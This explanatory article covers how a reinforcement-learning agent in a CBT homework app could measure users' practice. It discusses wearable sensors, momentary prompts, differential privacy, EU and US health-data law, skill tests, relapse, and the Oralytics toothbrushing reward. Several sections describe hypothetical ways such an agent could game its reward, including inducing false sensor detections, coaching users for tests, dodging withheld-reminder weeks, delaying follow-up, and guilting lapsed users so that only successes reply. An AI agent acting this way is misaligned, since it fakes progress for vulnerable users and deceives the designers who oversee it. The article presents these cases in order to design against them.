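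Ruth's exercise also requires other people. Ahmed and colleagues' smartwatch system detects conversation by recording 15 seconds of sound every 90 seconds. It checks for voices, laughter and similar cues, and then for whether the wearer is one of the speakers. Thirty-eight people at a US university wore the watch for about three days each. It detected 1,691 interactions, and the wearers confirmed 77 per cent of those they were sure about. For individual wearers, the share ranged from 27 to 100 per cent. Televisions and other devices were playing speech during about two thirds of the false detections. A detection from this watch would be reliable for some users and wrong most of the time for others, and it would not show whether Ruth was talking to Martin.

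Fear is harder to detect than location. In *Regression-Based Approach to Anxiety Estimation of Spider Phobics During Behavioural Avoidance Tasks*, Grensing, Hildebrand and colleagues (2025) had 25 people with a spider phobia approach real and virtual spiders while a wristband recorded heart rate, skin conductance (which rises with sweating) and skin temperature. Participants rated their anxiety from 0 to 100 at set points. For the 23 with usable data, the researchers rescaled the ratings so that 0 was each person's lowest rating and 1 their highest, then trained models to estimate the rescaled ratings from the wristband data.

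During the tasks, the best model using only the body signals had a typical error (root mean squared error) of 0.33. Adding the current task as an input reduced the error to 0.27, which is still about 22 points for someone whose ratings ran from 10 to 90. The paper gives a much smaller "mean absolute error" of 0.077, but this is close to the square of 0.27, so it is probably a mislabeled mean squared error. Grensing and colleagues don't state whether they tested the model on people whose data wasn't used to train it, and the error for a new user could be larger.

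All of this took place in a laboratory, where an experimenter knew that a spider was in the room. *Passive Measurement of Autonomic Arousal in Real-World Settings* (2025) notes that in daily life, pleasant events change the body in much the same way as stress, and that detectors also have to allow for exercise and a loosely worn device. In *Wearable Sensor-based Multimodal Physiological Responses of Socially Anxious Individuals across Social Contexts*, Toner, Rucker and colleagues (2023) studied 46 people with moderate to severe social anxiety symptoms. Sensor data distinguished being alone from being in an interaction more reliably than they distinguished mildly threatening interactions from very threatening ones. Ruth's wristband might show that she was with other people, but probably not whether she was facing what she feared.

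More equipment can help measure practice quality more closely. *Lessons learned from a multimodal sensor-based eHealth approach* describes treatment for children with OCD. Their heart rate rose during exposure, wrist sensors picked up repetitive movements such as hand washing, and eye tracking showed that they mostly looked at the object that distressed them. A washing movement during an exposure could be a compulsion, which clinicians watch for when they rate quality. But the children wore a chest strap, motion sensors and eye-tracking glasses, and carried a tablet in a small backpack, and few adults would use all of that in a public place such as a canteen.

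*Predicting Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Events in Children and Adolescents in the Wild* reports that heart patterns can help distinguish exposure from mental effort and physical activity, but that they vary greatly from person to person during exposure. Body signals are therefore most useful when the app has other evidence that an exposure is happening. In one study covered by the review *Cardiorespiratory Assessments in Panic Disorder Facilitated by Wearable Devices*, researchers used a sports watch to compare the heart rates of 85 patients on repeated bus rides, and did not have to detect the rides from heart rate.

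Asking users to report their practice is simpler, and trials still do it. In *Examining the Efficacy of a Telehealth-Based Virtual Reality Clinic in Treating Adults*, patients with phobias received a link to a short survey for each exposure exercise. They entered the date and time, their anxiety before and after the exercise, and their peak anxiety. These ratings give more information about the exercise than a pulse reading does, but users can make them up.

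### Reappraisal

When Ruth's sister cancels and Ruth reminds herself about the sick child, a sensor can detect almost nothing. *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions* (Zaehringer, Jennen-Steinmetz and colleagues, 2020) combined 78 studies in which healthy adults tried to calm a negative emotion on instruction. Effects of reappraisal on measures such as heart rate and skin conductance were small on average and highly inconsistent. Activity in the frowning muscle and the size of the startle blink gave more consistent results, but recording them requires electrodes on the face.

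Wearables may do slightly better at detecting the opposite habit, rumination, which is going over the same negative thought again and again, but *The Potential of Wearable Sensors for Detecting Cognitive Rumination* found only nine studies. An evening without rumination also doesn't mean that Ruth reappraised anything, since she may just have had a good day.

Text offers more information about skill use. *Emotion Regulation is Associated with Increases in Linguistic Measures* (Nook, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) analysed what 217 people wrote while looking at unpleasant pictures. When people tried to reinterpret a picture, their language became more distant and abstract. For example, they used "I" and present-tense verbs less often. The shift was only modestly related to how much better they felt.

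A reward for distant wording would be easy to game. To check their scoring, Nook and colleagues rewrote "I am scared and I hate that the spider is so huge" with "he" and the past tense. This changes the distance score radically, but the writer is just as scared of the spider. An agent given this reward could ask Ruth to write about herself as "she" and never help her look for evidence about Martin.

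A language model can rate text by its meaning rather than its pronoun count. Fisher and colleagues had GPT-4o rate from 1 to 5 how active the teenagers sounded in short answers about their day. Its ratings agreed well with those of a trained person who rated 478 of the answers using the same instructions (a weighted kappa of 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement). The ratings tracked mood on the same day but did not predict later changes in symptoms. If Ruth keeps a diary, a similar rater could look for reappraisal in it. Reading her private messages would catch more unprompted reappraisal, but that is the kind of surveillance a homework app should avoid.

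### Why a good detector can be wrong half the time

Suppose a detector checks each of Ruth's 14 waking hours for relaxation practice, and she practises in one of them. The detector catches 80 per cent of practice hours (its sensitivity) and raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of the others. On an average day it produces

$$1 \times 0.80 = 0.80 \text{ true detections}, \qquad 13 \times 0.05 = 0.65 \text{ false ones}$$

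so only 0.80 / 1.45, or 55 per cent, of its detections are right. The detector isn't bad. There are simply 13 times as many hours in which it can make a false alarm as hours in which it can be right.

When an exercise is rarer, a smaller share of detections is correct. Ruth's canteen lunch takes up one of the week's 98 waking hours, so the same detector would produce 0.80 true detections a week and 4.85 false ones, and 14 per cent of its detections would be right. If each detection earned the agent a point, it would average 5.65 points in a week with the lunch and 4.9 in a week without it, while chance alone typically moves the total by about two points. The agent would need many weeks to learn whether its advice had any effect. It could learn more quickly to raise its score by causing false detections, for example by suggesting a brisk climb up the stairs if the detector classifies exertion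 as fear.

Ahmed and colleagues' 77 per cent is probably higher partly because conversation is common, so more of the watch's detections correspond to real interactions. A homework app can gain a similar advantage by checking only when practice is likely. Suppose Ruth uses the app to plan to go on Thursday at noon, and she goes in 40 per cent of weeks. If the detector checks only that hour, it makes 0.4 × 0.80 = 0.32 true detections and 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 false ones per week, so 91 per cent of its detections are right. It also collects one hour of data instead of 98. However, it misses anything Ruth does on her own initiative.

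### Asking at the right moment

*Momentary assessment* means asking people short questions on a phone during daily life, close to the events in question. It is the main way to study skills that sensors can't detect. In *Interpersonal emotion regulation in daily life*, an app prompted people with and without depressive disorders three times a day for 14 days, at random times between 10 a.m. and 6 p.m. Each time, they thought of their most intense emotional event since the last prompt and rated statements such as "I thought about the situation in a different way" from 0 to 10. *Emotion regulation variability and flexibility in daily life show distinct associations* used a fixed two-hour period, with one statement about changing one's thinking and another about stepping back to see things from a different perspective.

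Random prompts often record little skill use. In *Too Little, Too Much*, people used reappraisal least of the six strategies they rated, and they rated it zero in 15 per cent of answers. An app tracking how often Ruth reappraises therefore has to ask her many questions for each useful answer.

People tire of answering repeated prompts. Fisher and colleagues sent the adolescents two or three surveys a day for five days every other week, and the share completed fell from 62 per cent in the first two weeks to 52 per cent in the last two. In Ahmed and colleagues' preliminary test, people found the prompts a burden on days with a lot of social contact, which are the days that matter most for someone like Ruth. The team then shortened the study to three days and allowed at most four interaction prompts an hour. The watch asked as many follow-up questions after a no as after a yes, and a homework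 check should do the same. Participants gave 91 per cent of their answers about detected interactions within two hours of the prompt, but they could earn up to 50 dollars for wearing the watch and answering promptly, and Ruth's app can hardly pay her for her answers.

Asking people about their skill use can also change what they do. Before *Interpersonal emotion regulation in daily life* began, a researcher explained reappraisal and the other strategies to the participants, with definitions and examples. The participants then received up to 42 reminders to think about those strategies. For a patient, that is close to a short course in the skill. It might help Ruth, but a rise in her ratings would no longer show that the app's advice had worked. Writing out answers may also alter repetitive thoughts, as *Language of Perseverative Thoughts Predicts Emotion Regulation Strategy Choice* acknowledges.

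Designers can measure this effect by randomly giving some users many questions and others few. If the group with more questions also reports more practice on a test that both groups take, the questions are prompting some of that practice. Designers can reduce the burden on each user by spreading the questions across many users. With 1,000 users who each answer on two random days a week, the app gets 2,000 answers a week and can estimate the average rate of practice to within roughly one percentage point, although it learns little about any one person. The designer should set the random times, because an agent that chose them could ask about the canteen only on days when Ruth was likely to have gone.

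### Keeping the raw data on the phone

Each of these methods produces data that Ruth may not want a company to hold. With *on-device processing*, her phone analyses the raw data and sends the company only a conclusion, such as "stayed 20 minutes". Someone who hacks the company's server then can't find a record of her movements. But the conclusion can also be sensitive, since a record of completed exposures reveals that she is being treated for anxiety. The method also doesn't protect the data on her phone from a partner who picks it up unlocked, and a later software update could change what the phone sends.

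Ahmed and colleagues' watch made its decisions on the device and deleted the raw sound within seconds. But it also kept a spectrogram, a detailed record of the sound's energy at each pitch from moment to moment, and uploaded it to a cloud server. This is more private than raw audio, as the researchers say, but speech software can turn a detailed spectrogram back into recognisable speech. The microphone also picks up people who never agreed to the study. If Ruth wore the watch, Martin's only warning would be the word "Recording…" on its screen.

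*Federated learning* lets an agent learn from many users while their diaries and location histories stay on their phones. Each phone trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the server only the changes to the model's parameters. The server averages these changes and returns an improved model.

The changes Ruth's phone sends can still reveal to the server what she did. Under the simple learning rule from her lunchtime reminder, with an estimate of 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.2, a change of +0.1 means the reward was 1 and she went to the canteen, and a change of −0.1 means she didn't. Changes to a large model are harder to interpret, but researchers have reconstructed training images and text from them.

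*Secure aggregation* partly closes this gap. Each phone adds random numbers to its changes, and these numbers cancel out in the total, so the server can recover the sum but not any single phone's changes. The sum can still reveal something if the group is small, or if someone can compare a total that includes Ruth with one that doesn't.

### Adding noise to a yes or no

*Local differential privacy* protects Ruth even from the company that runs the app, because her phone randomises her answer before sending it. For a yes/no report, the phone uses *randomized response*, which the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965 for embarrassing survey questions. It sends the true answer with a certain probability and the opposite answer otherwise.

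A number called ε (epsilon) sets how much the report may reveal. Whatever the phone sends, the chance of sending it may be at most e^ε times as high under one true answer as under the other. A smaller ε means more privacy. For a yes/no report, this gives

$$P(\text{send the true answer}) = \frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1 + e^{\varepsilon}}, \qquad \text{which at } \varepsilon = 1 \text{ is } \frac{2.718}{3.718} \approx 0.73$$

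Suppose the company thinks it equally likely that Ruth went to the canteen or stayed in her car. If it receives a "yes", it should think there is a 73 per cent chance that she went. She can still plausibly say that the phone flipped her answer.

The flips distort the total in a known way, so the company can correct for them. If s is the share of reports that say yes, its estimate of the true rate is

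$$\hat{p} = \frac{s - 0.269}{0.462}$$

where 0.269 is the chance of a flip and 0.462 is the difference between 0.731 and 0.269. Dividing by 0.462 also enlarges the random error. At a true rate of 50 per cent, the standard error from n independent reports is

$$\frac{\sqrt{0.25/n}}{0.462}$$

| Number of reports | Standard error without noise | Standard error at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 (one user, one week) | 0.19 | 0.41 |
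| 7,000 (a thousand users, one week) | 0.006 | 0.013 |

An estimate of 50 per cent from seven reports is compatible with almost anything from never practising to practising every day, while the same estimate from seven thousand reports is accurate to within about two and a half percentage points. The method can therefore support learning across users, but it reveals hardly anything about one user's week.

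An agent can learn from these reports with an ordinary learning rule. If the designers count a reported yes as 1.58 and a reported no as −0.58, the flips cancel out and the average reward equals the true rate of yes answers. Suppose half of the 7,000 reports follow one reminder and half follow another. A difference of ten percentage points between the reminders' yes rates would be easy to detect, but a five-point difference would be about twice its standard error and easy to miss. The noise does not correct over-reporting, because a false "done" is as likely to be flipped as a true one.

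Privacy loss adds up over reports. Seven daily reports at ε = 1 can together reveal as much as a single report at ε = 7, which raises the limiting factor from 2.7 to about 1,100. If Ruth's true answer is the same all week, someone who guesses it from the majority of her seven reports will be right 91 per cent of the time. To keep the whole week within ε = 1, her phone would have to use ε = 1/7 for each report. It would then send the truth only 54 per cent of the time, and the standard error for 7,000 reports would grow to about 0.08. Companies that advertise a value of ε should therefore say whether it covers a report, a day or a whole course of treatment.

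Adding noise to an answer also doesn't hide who sent it. If reports arrive from Ruth's account every Thursday at one o'clock, the company still knows that she uses a CBT app and can guess that she takes lunch at noon.

If users trust the company or an independent body to hold their true answers, that organization can add noise once, to the total. At ε = 1, a count from 7,000 people who each give one answer would typically be off by one or two people. The drawback is that a complete set of true answers is stored somewhere.

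A homework app could sensibly keep Ruth's exact answers on her phone, as part of the agent's state, and send only noisy copies to train the shared policy. The app can then respond to her skipping Thursday, while the company learns only which reminders tend to work. Her therapist also needs the exact record, but Ruth can share it separately.

### What users accept

Patients are generally willing to use wearables in mental health treatment, though many have concerns about privacy or don't understand what the data are for. Actual use is a stricter test than stated willingness. In the InMe trial, 38 of the 46 people who rated the watch's comfort found it comfortable, but another 49 who attended the same session gave no rating. In Kim and colleagues' study, participants went without the phone on a high proportion of days, which suggests that many older patients won't carry even a phone everywhere.

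People may accept closer monitoring when a clinician uses it to help them. HealthDay's *Wearable Technology Device Can Optimize In Vivo Exposure for PTSD* (2023) describes a trial of Bio Ware, a device for exposure exercises outside the clinic. The researchers assigned 40 people with post-traumatic stress disorder either to use the device alone or to have a clinician guide them remotely during the exercise. Twenty-three of the 40 completed at least eight therapy sessions and used the device in at least one exposure. Some of the others probably left because of the therapy rather than the device, but a reward based on device data would have had little or nothing to use for many of them.

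An app should work with every sensor off and let users switch each one on separately. The agent's reward also must not depend on whether users turn sensors on. If the agent receives more reward when users share their location, it has an incentive to press them to share it.

### Data-protection law in the EU and the US

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats health data as a special category that companies may process only on specific grounds, such as the user's explicit consent or care by a professional bound to secrecy. Ruth's thought records clearly fall into this category. Step counts that the app uses to assess her depression most likely do too, because the EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that the special protection covers data that reveal sensitive facts only by inference. Randomised reports remain personal data as long as the company can link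 them to her account. Fines can reach 20 million euros or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Actual fines have been smaller. In 2021 the Finnish authorities fined the psychotherapy provider Vastaamo 608,000 euros for poor security, after a hacker stole patients' records and used them to blackmail some of the patients. In 2025 the Italian regulator fined the company behind Replika, a companion chatbot, 5 million euros, partly because it had not identified a valid legal basis for processing users' data.

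The United States has no equivalent general law. HIPAA, the federal medical privacy law, applies to an app that a clinic provides as part of treatment, but usually not to one that Ruth downloads herself. The main federal enforcer for those apps is the Federal Trade Commission, which acts against unfair or deceptive practices. In 2023 it required the online therapy company BetterHelp to pay $7.8 million, alleging that the company had promised to keep users' health information private and then shared it with Facebook, Snapchat and others for advertising. In 2024 Cerebral, another online mental health company, agreed to pay more than $7 million in a similar case.

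Some states go further. Washington's My Health My Data Act requires consent before a company collects health data beyond what it needs to provide the service, and a separate signed authorisation before it sells that data. Residents can sue companies that violate it.

The FTC also enforces the Health Breach Notification Rule, which was amended in 2024 to clarify that it covers health apps outside HIPAA. Under this rule, a breach includes a company's own disclosure of data without the user's authorisation. If Ruth's app combined her entries with readings from her watch and passed them to an advertiser without asking her, the company would generally have to notify her and the FTC, as it would after a hack.

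## Measuring whether skills are used without the app

A code at the canteen door can show that Ruth ate there on Thursday, but not whether she would have gone without the app's 11:30 message. Her homework is meant to lead to generalization, which means using the skill elsewhere without the app, and the app doesn't record most of that use.

### Five degrees of independence

| Degree | Ruth's example | What the app records |
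|---|---|---|
| Inside the app | She fills in a thought record while the app guides her from column to column | every word |
| After a reminder | She gets the message and goes to the canteen | the message and her answer |
| Unprompted, with the app's help | She opens the app herself after a tense meeting | a session with no reminder before it |
| Unprompted and alone | She goes to the canteen on a day without a message | nothing, unless someone asks |
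| Applied to a new problem | She reappraises her sister's cancelled visit | nothing, unless someone asks |

The app records less as Ruth becomes more independent, so a reward based on its logs comes mostly from the first two rows.

Designers have to decide how long after a reminder an exercise still counts as prompted. If the limit is 24 hours, an agent can send its message 25 hours before the exercise and collect the reward for unprompted practice. The list also combines how much help a person had with how new the problem was. It is better to record these separately, because Ruth could open the app for help with her sister, which would be a new problem but not independent use. More independence is not always better, since opening the app may be the most sensible thing she can do on a very bad evening.

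### Why a prompted habit can fail

People often recall things more easily in conditions like those in which they learned them. In 1975 Duncan Godden and Alan Baddeley had divers learn lists of 36 words on land or under water. The divers recalled an average of 11 to 14 words when tested in the same place and 8 or 9 when tested in the other. Jaap Murre's 2021 replication did not find this difference, so surroundings probably matter less than the original result implies.

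The evidence is stronger for fear. Mark Bouton and others have shown that a rat that learns to fear a tone in one box and loses that fear in a second box often fears the tone again when it returns to the first. Exposure seems to add a new memory tied to its circumstances without erasing the old one. If an encouraging message has arrived during each of Ruth's lunches, the message may be one of those circumstances.

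A prompt also makes a skill easier to use. To reappraise alone, Ruth has to notice the thought "she's sick of me", recognise it as the kind she has learned to examine, and remember how. When a message suggests a thought record, she can skip most of this, so she practises filling in columns but not noticing. This matters because recalling something unaided helps people retain it, as Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke showed in 2006. Some students read a passage four times, while others read it once and then recalled it from memory three times. Five minutes later the rereaders remembered more of it (83 per cent against 71), so an agent rewarded for that score would choose rereading. A week later, though, the rereaders remembered less (40 per cent against 61).

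Something similar happens with reminders in apps. Katarzyna Stawarz, Anna Cox and Ann Blandford found in 2015 that relying on reminders helped people repeat a new behaviour but made it harder for the behaviour to become automatic. Tying the behaviour to an event in the day worked better. For Ruth, that event could be closing the ledger before lunch, which she will still do after she deletes the app.

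### Three tests of CBT skill

Jacques Barber and Robert DeRubeis developed the Ways of Responding task in 1992. The person reads six stressful situations, such as being turned down for several jobs, each with a negative first thought. She then writes what else she would think and what she would do. Raters divide her answer into single thoughts and sort them into 25 categories, some positive (making a specific plan) and some negative (avoiding the situation). The score is the number of positive thoughts minus the number of negative thoughts. Because the task supplies the first thought, it doesn't test whether the person would have noticed it herself.

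Adler, Strunk and Fazio (2014), in *What Changes in Cognitive Therapy for Depression?*, used the task with 44 patients before and after 16 weeks of cognitive therapy, Beck's original form of CBT. Before treatment, the patients scored 1.82 standard deviations below a matched group who had never been depressed. Their scores rose by 1.53 standard deviations, and after treatment the two groups no longer differed significantly. Depression fell more in patients whose skill improved more (r = .36 on an interviewer's rating and .30 on a questionnaire). Barber and DeRubeis (2001), in *Change in Compensatory Skills in Cognitive Therapy for Depression*, found a smaller improvement of 0.70 standard deviations in 27 patients after 12 weeks.

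Part of these gains may reflect better mood, since less depressed people write fewer negative thoughts and those thoughts lower the score. But Adler and colleagues also tested how quickly patients associated themselves with being valued by others, and this automatic association did not change during treatment. The test was not very reliable before treatment, so the lack of change is weak evidence. If the finding is right, therapy taught patients to answer their negative thoughts but did not stop the thoughts, so Ruth will still need the skill after she stops using the app.

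Scoring the Ways of Responding task is laborious. In the 2014 study, two raters coded every thought and a third settled disagreements, after about 30 hours of practice each. Strunk, Hollars and colleagues (2014) therefore developed a questionnaire, the Competencies of Cognitive Therapy Scale, in *Assessing Patients’ Cognitive Therapy Skills*. Patients rate 29 statements about their use of skills from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). In 67 patients, the ratings correlated with scores on the task, and patients whose ratings rose more tended to have larger improvements in depression. *Frequency and change mechanisms of psychotherapy among depressed patients* describes a nine-item version for therapists, which covers how often, how well and how independently patients use the skills. Independent use is the right thing to rate, but a therapist knows about Ruth's week mainly from what Ruth tells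 her.

The questionnaire would make a poor reward in its present form. Buss, Rutter and colleagues (2021) gave it to 410 people online and found that its items did not fit a single scale of skill (*The Road to Cognitive Skill Acquisition*). *Measuring Patients' Acquisition of Therapy Skills in Psychotherapy for Depression* also reports this. The factor that most items shared correlated with reappraisal (.53) but not with depression (.05). Higher ratings on two items were associated with more depression, probably because agreeing with them implies having it. One is about recognising that inaccurate negative thoughts help to maintain "my depression". An agent rewarded for high ratings on those items would lose reward when Ruth recovered and could no longer truthfully agree.

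*Skills of Cognitive Therapy (SoCT)* (Jarrett, Vittengl and colleagues, 2011) presents a shorter measure. Several hundred patients and their therapists rated 33 items in the middle and at the end of treatment, and the final measure keeps eight about understanding and using basic skills. Ratings run from 1 (never) to 5 (always or when needed). The words "when needed" are useful because Ruth can still get a 5 in a month when she needs the skill only once. But the eight ratings take only a minute or two to fill in, and an agent could very easily coach someone on them.

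### Skill at the end of treatment and later relapse

Among people whose depression responds to CBT, about 29 per cent relapse or have a new episode within a year, and 54 per cent within two years. If tests of skill can identify who will stay well, they are far more useful than another measure of how a person feels on the last day of treatment.

The main evidence comes from *Patients' Competence in and Performance of Cognitive Therapy Skills* (Strunk, DeRubeis and colleagues, 2007), a study of 35 patients who had responded to cognitive therapy for moderate to severe depression. Patients with better Ways of Responding scores at the end of treatment were less likely to relapse over the next year, as were patients whom raters had judged better at using the skills in recorded sessions. The link with Ways of Responding scores held after the researchers controlled for symptoms remaining at the end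 of treatment, so better mood is less likely to explain it.

At the usual relapse rate, only about ten of the 35 people in the sample would have relapsed, so two or three people could change the result considerably. The study also left out everyone who dropped out or did not respond, and it could not rule out a shared cause such as a more supportive family. Buss and colleagues say the Competencies scale also predicts relapse, but they cite the paper by Strunk and colleagues, whose abstract reports only on skills and symptoms before and after treatment.

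Two other findings support this idea. Adler, Conklin and Strunk reported in 2013 that people with better coping skills had smaller increases in depressive symptoms after stressful events, even outside treatment. Zindel Segal and colleagues found in 2006 that patients were more likely to relapse if making them briefly sad brought back their old attitudes. Segal's result suggests that a test on a good day may overrate someone's skill, since she will need it when her mood is low.

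No one has shown that training an agent to raise these scores would prevent relapse. A randomised trial of skill training would give stronger evidence than a correlation, and *Skill Improvement Through Learning in Therapy (SKILT)* is the protocol for one. It measures skill with the Ways of Responding task before the training and again a week after.

### Weeks without reminders

The most direct way to find out whether Ruth needs the reminder is not to send it. Suppose the app omits the Thursday message in one randomly chosen week out of four, and that two agents get these results:

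| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Practise in weeks with a reminder | 70% | 85% |
| Practise in weeks without one | 60% | 35% |
| Average over four weeks | 67.5% | 72.5% |

Agent B, whose users have come to depend on it, gets a higher reward than agent A if the reward is for completion, but a lower one if the reward is based only on the weeks without reminders.

Each time the app withholds a reminder, agent A's users miss a tenth of an exercise on average and agent B's users miss half of one, so the people who rely most on the app lose the most practice. Someone as ill as Owen should probably be exempt, and the app must never withhold safety messages or access to help. One user's results are also very noisy. Five weeks without reminders give a standard error of about 22 percentage points for Ruth alone, compared with 1.5 points for a thousand users who each have one such week.

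An agent can game this measure. If it knows which week its reminders will be blocked, it can press the exercise on Ruth the Sunday before. If only the formal reminder is blocked, it can mention Thursday's lunch while chatting about something else. Designers should therefore choose the week at random, hide the choice from the agent and block every message about the exercise. They should not reward a small gap between weeks with and without reminders, because Agent B could close its gap by making its reminders so dull that only 35 per cent of users practise in either kind of week.

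Suppose the agent teaches Ruth to set her own phone alarm. The alarm would raise her practice in the silent weeks, but it would also keep working after the app is removed, so it seems fair to reward the agent for teaching it. One silent week is a short test, because Ruth may still remember last week's message. She could be practicing much less after four weeks without messages. Asking her on Friday whether she went can also remind her to go the following week, so the app should ask only once, at the end of a longer gap.

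### New written scenarios

An app could give Ruth three situations to write about at the start and three different ones at the end, as the protocol for *Skill Improvement Through Learning in Therapy (SKILT)* does. Neither set should resemble her homework. If the second set is easier, better answers could be mistaken for learning, so half the users should get the sets in the opposite order.

This measure takes users perhaps half an hour of writing and requires people with depression to imagine rejection and failure. It also favours those who write easily. Language models could replace the raters, but an agent trained on a model's ratings may learn to aim for whatever that model rates highly.

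Coaching is the bigger problem. In a scenario where a friend hasn't replied for a week, Ruth might write that she would think her friend was fed up with her, then remember that the friend is moving house, and ring on Saturday. She scores 1, for two positive thoughts minus one negative. A coached user might write that she would look at the evidence, consider other explanations, ask what she would tell a friend, make a plan and do something pleasant. She scores 5, although she hasn't thought about the friend.

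The task's second score is an overall rating, from 1 to 7, of how well the response would improve mood or suit the person's needs, so it should be lower for the recited list. Designers can also separate the answers from their scenarios and have a rater match them. Ruth's answer would fit only the scenario about the friend who hasn't replied, while the coached answer would fit any of them. Designers also need to keep the test scenarios out of the agent's training data and retire each one after use.

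Coaching users for a test is hard to separate from teaching them the skill, because a therapist also wants Ruth to remember to look at the evidence. The difference is whether she does it without a test question to prompt her. If an agent's users get better at the scenarios but practise no more in weeks without reminders, the agent has probably taught them only how to answer the scenarios. Questionnaires are even easier to coach for. Adler and colleagues suspect that some patients learn which beliefs their therapist considers healthy and endorse them without fully believing them. The *Healthy Campus Trial*, a protocol for testing a CBT app with university students, measures skill at changing one's thoughts with six items from the Competencies scale, each rated from 0 to 3. Such a short measure is convenient for a trial, but an agent could coach a user to the maximum score of 18 in one conversation.

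### Follow-up after the app

Ruth stops using the app in September, and in March someone asks her how she handled the last few bad moments at work. This is the best of the three designs because by then no reminders are helping her to use the skills. Answering takes her ten minutes, but the company has to keep her contact details for months, and the question may remind her of a period she would like to forget.

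An agent could avoid a bad follow-up result by keeping a user from leaving the app. If follow-up starts six months after the last session, one friendly message every few weeks postpones it indefinitely. Designers should set the follow-up date when the user signs up and stop the agent's messages well before then. The agent could also influence who responds, for example by encouraging only users who are doing well to take part. People not involved with the app should therefore invite every user, with the same wording.

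The follow-up result arrives very late for an agent to learn from. With a twelve-week course and a follow-up six months after it, the agent's first message is scored 38 weeks later. An agent that updates its policy weekly will have changed it dozens of times by then, and credit for Ruth's single answer has to be divided among all the messages she received. The usual way of valuing later rewards doesn't help. If each week's delay cut a reward to 85 per cent of its value, as each session's delay did for Sam, an outcome 38 weeks away would count for about 0.2 per cent of its full value. Follow-up is therefore more useful for choosing between two finished versions of an agent than for correcting one from week to week.

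### When users don't answer

If Ruth ignores the March message, the company won't know why. She may be well and no longer think about the canteen, she may be back in her car every lunchtime and ashamed of it, or she may have found the app tedious.

Even well-run studies lose participants. Of the 67 patients who began treatment in the study by Adler and colleagues, 23 left early or missed the final assessment, which paid ten dollars an hour. The reported improvement of 1.53 standard deviations covers only the other 44. If the 23 learned nothing, the average across all 67 would be about 1.0. Of those who left, 30 per cent were not white, compared with 9 per cent of those who completed treatment.

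Missing answers can even make the less effective agent look better. Suppose two agents each have 1,000 former users. Agent C has taught 50 per cent of its users to use a skill alone, and agent D has taught 40 per cent. Half of agent C's users answer the follow-up, and those who use the skill are as likely to answer as those who don't. Agent D kept telling people that it was counting on them, so those who have stopped using the skill mostly avoid the question.

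| | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| Use the skill alone | 500, of whom 250 answer | 400, of whom 240 answer |
| Do not use it | 500, of whom 250 answer | 600, of whom 120 answer |
| Rate among those who answer | 250 / 500 = 50% | 240 / 360 = 67% |
| True rate | 50% | 40% |

Counting only users who reply puts agent D 17 points ahead when it is really 10 points behind, and the reward would teach it to keep making lapsed users feel guilty. If non-replies count as failures, the agents nearly tie, at 25 per cent for C and 24 per cent for D. This method also counts every recovered user who ignores the message as a failure, and lets an agent increase its reward by getting its successful users to reply.

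A better remedy is to pick some of the silent users at random and try much harder to reach them. If researchers phone 100 of agent D's 640 and all of them answer truthfully, about 25 will say they still use the skill. The estimate for all of agent D's users is then

$$\frac{240 + 0.25 \times 640}{1000} = 40\%$$

with a standard error of just under 3 percentage points. In practice some people won't pick up the phone either, and if those are the ones who have relapsed, the estimate will still be too high. The caller should be a person who can arrange help, because some of the people she reaches will be ill again.

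## Combining practice with costs, limits and checks in one reward

An agent can raise every measure of practice described so far without helping anyone, so a designer who still wants to reward practice has to add limits and checks. Oralytics, a well-documented example from dentistry, is an app whose agent decides twice a day whether to send a user a message about toothbrushing. Its reward credits brushing up to a cap and subtracts a penalty for messages likely to wear the user out.

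### The Oralytics reward

Users receive an electric toothbrush with sensors that record how long they brush and how hard they press. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, define the quality of a brushing session, Q, and the agent's reward, R, as

$$Q = \min(B - P,\ 180), \qquad R = Q - C$$

B is the seconds spent brushing, P is the seconds spent pressing too hard, and C is the penalty for sending a message. Dentists recommend brushing for 120 seconds, and the cap stops the reward from rising when people brush for more than 180 seconds.

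If the agent sends nothing, C is zero. If it sends a message,

$$C = \xi_1 \cdot 1[\bar{B} > 111]\cdot 1[\bar{A} > 0.5] \;+\; \xi_2 \cdot 1[\bar{A} > 0.8]$$

Each bracket equals 1 when the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. B̄ is the user's average brushing quality over the past week, and Ā is the share of recent occasions on which the agent sent a message. Both averages give more weight to recent days. The agent loses ξ₁ from its reward for messaging a good brusher who has received messages more than half the time, and ξ₂ for messaging anyone who has received them more than 80 per cent of the time. The team planned to set both ξ₁ and ξ₂ to 100.

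For example, a user might average 115 seconds of good brushing and have received messages on 60 per cent of recent occasions. If she brushes for 130 seconds and presses too hard for 10 of them, Q is 120. The reward is 120 if the agent sent no message and 20 if it sent one. A message would have to add 100 seconds of good brushing to make up for the deduction, which almost rules out messaging her. For a user who averages 60 seconds, the same message brings no deduction.

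The cost is needed because the agent's algorithm accounts only for the reward that follows each choice. Without the cost, it would not account for the chance that today's message makes the user less responsive next week. Trella and colleagues use the cost only to shape what the agent learns, and still judge its success by brushing quality alone.

The evidence for the cost term is weaker than it looks. The team tested it in a simulation built from the brushing records of 13 people, none of whom had received messages, so the team had to assume how users would respond. An agent with no cost term did worst in every version of the simulation, but the simulated users tired of messages at the same thresholds that trigger the cost, which almost guaranteed that result. *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions* (2026) models the user's engagement as a state that changes over time, instead of adjusting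 the reward.

### What deployment showed

The main trial, reported by Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024) in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*, ran from September 2023 to July 2024. They enrolled 79 people from dental clinics in Los Angeles for 70 days each and had usable data from 72. To check whether the agent had learned or had only been lucky, they repeatedly simulated the trial with messages having no effect in a given situation, then compared the agent's real estimates with the simulated ones.

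Two findings held up. Messages helped in the evening when people had been brushing poorly (about 28 seconds), had received few messages and had not opened the app the day before. They did not help in the morning when people were already brushing for about 100 seconds, had received more messages and had opened the app. A third pattern, a growing benefit for poor brushers in the morning, looked just as convincing in the agent's estimates, but similar patterns appeared in simulations with no effect. Designers of a homework app should run the same check before concluding that a reminder works.

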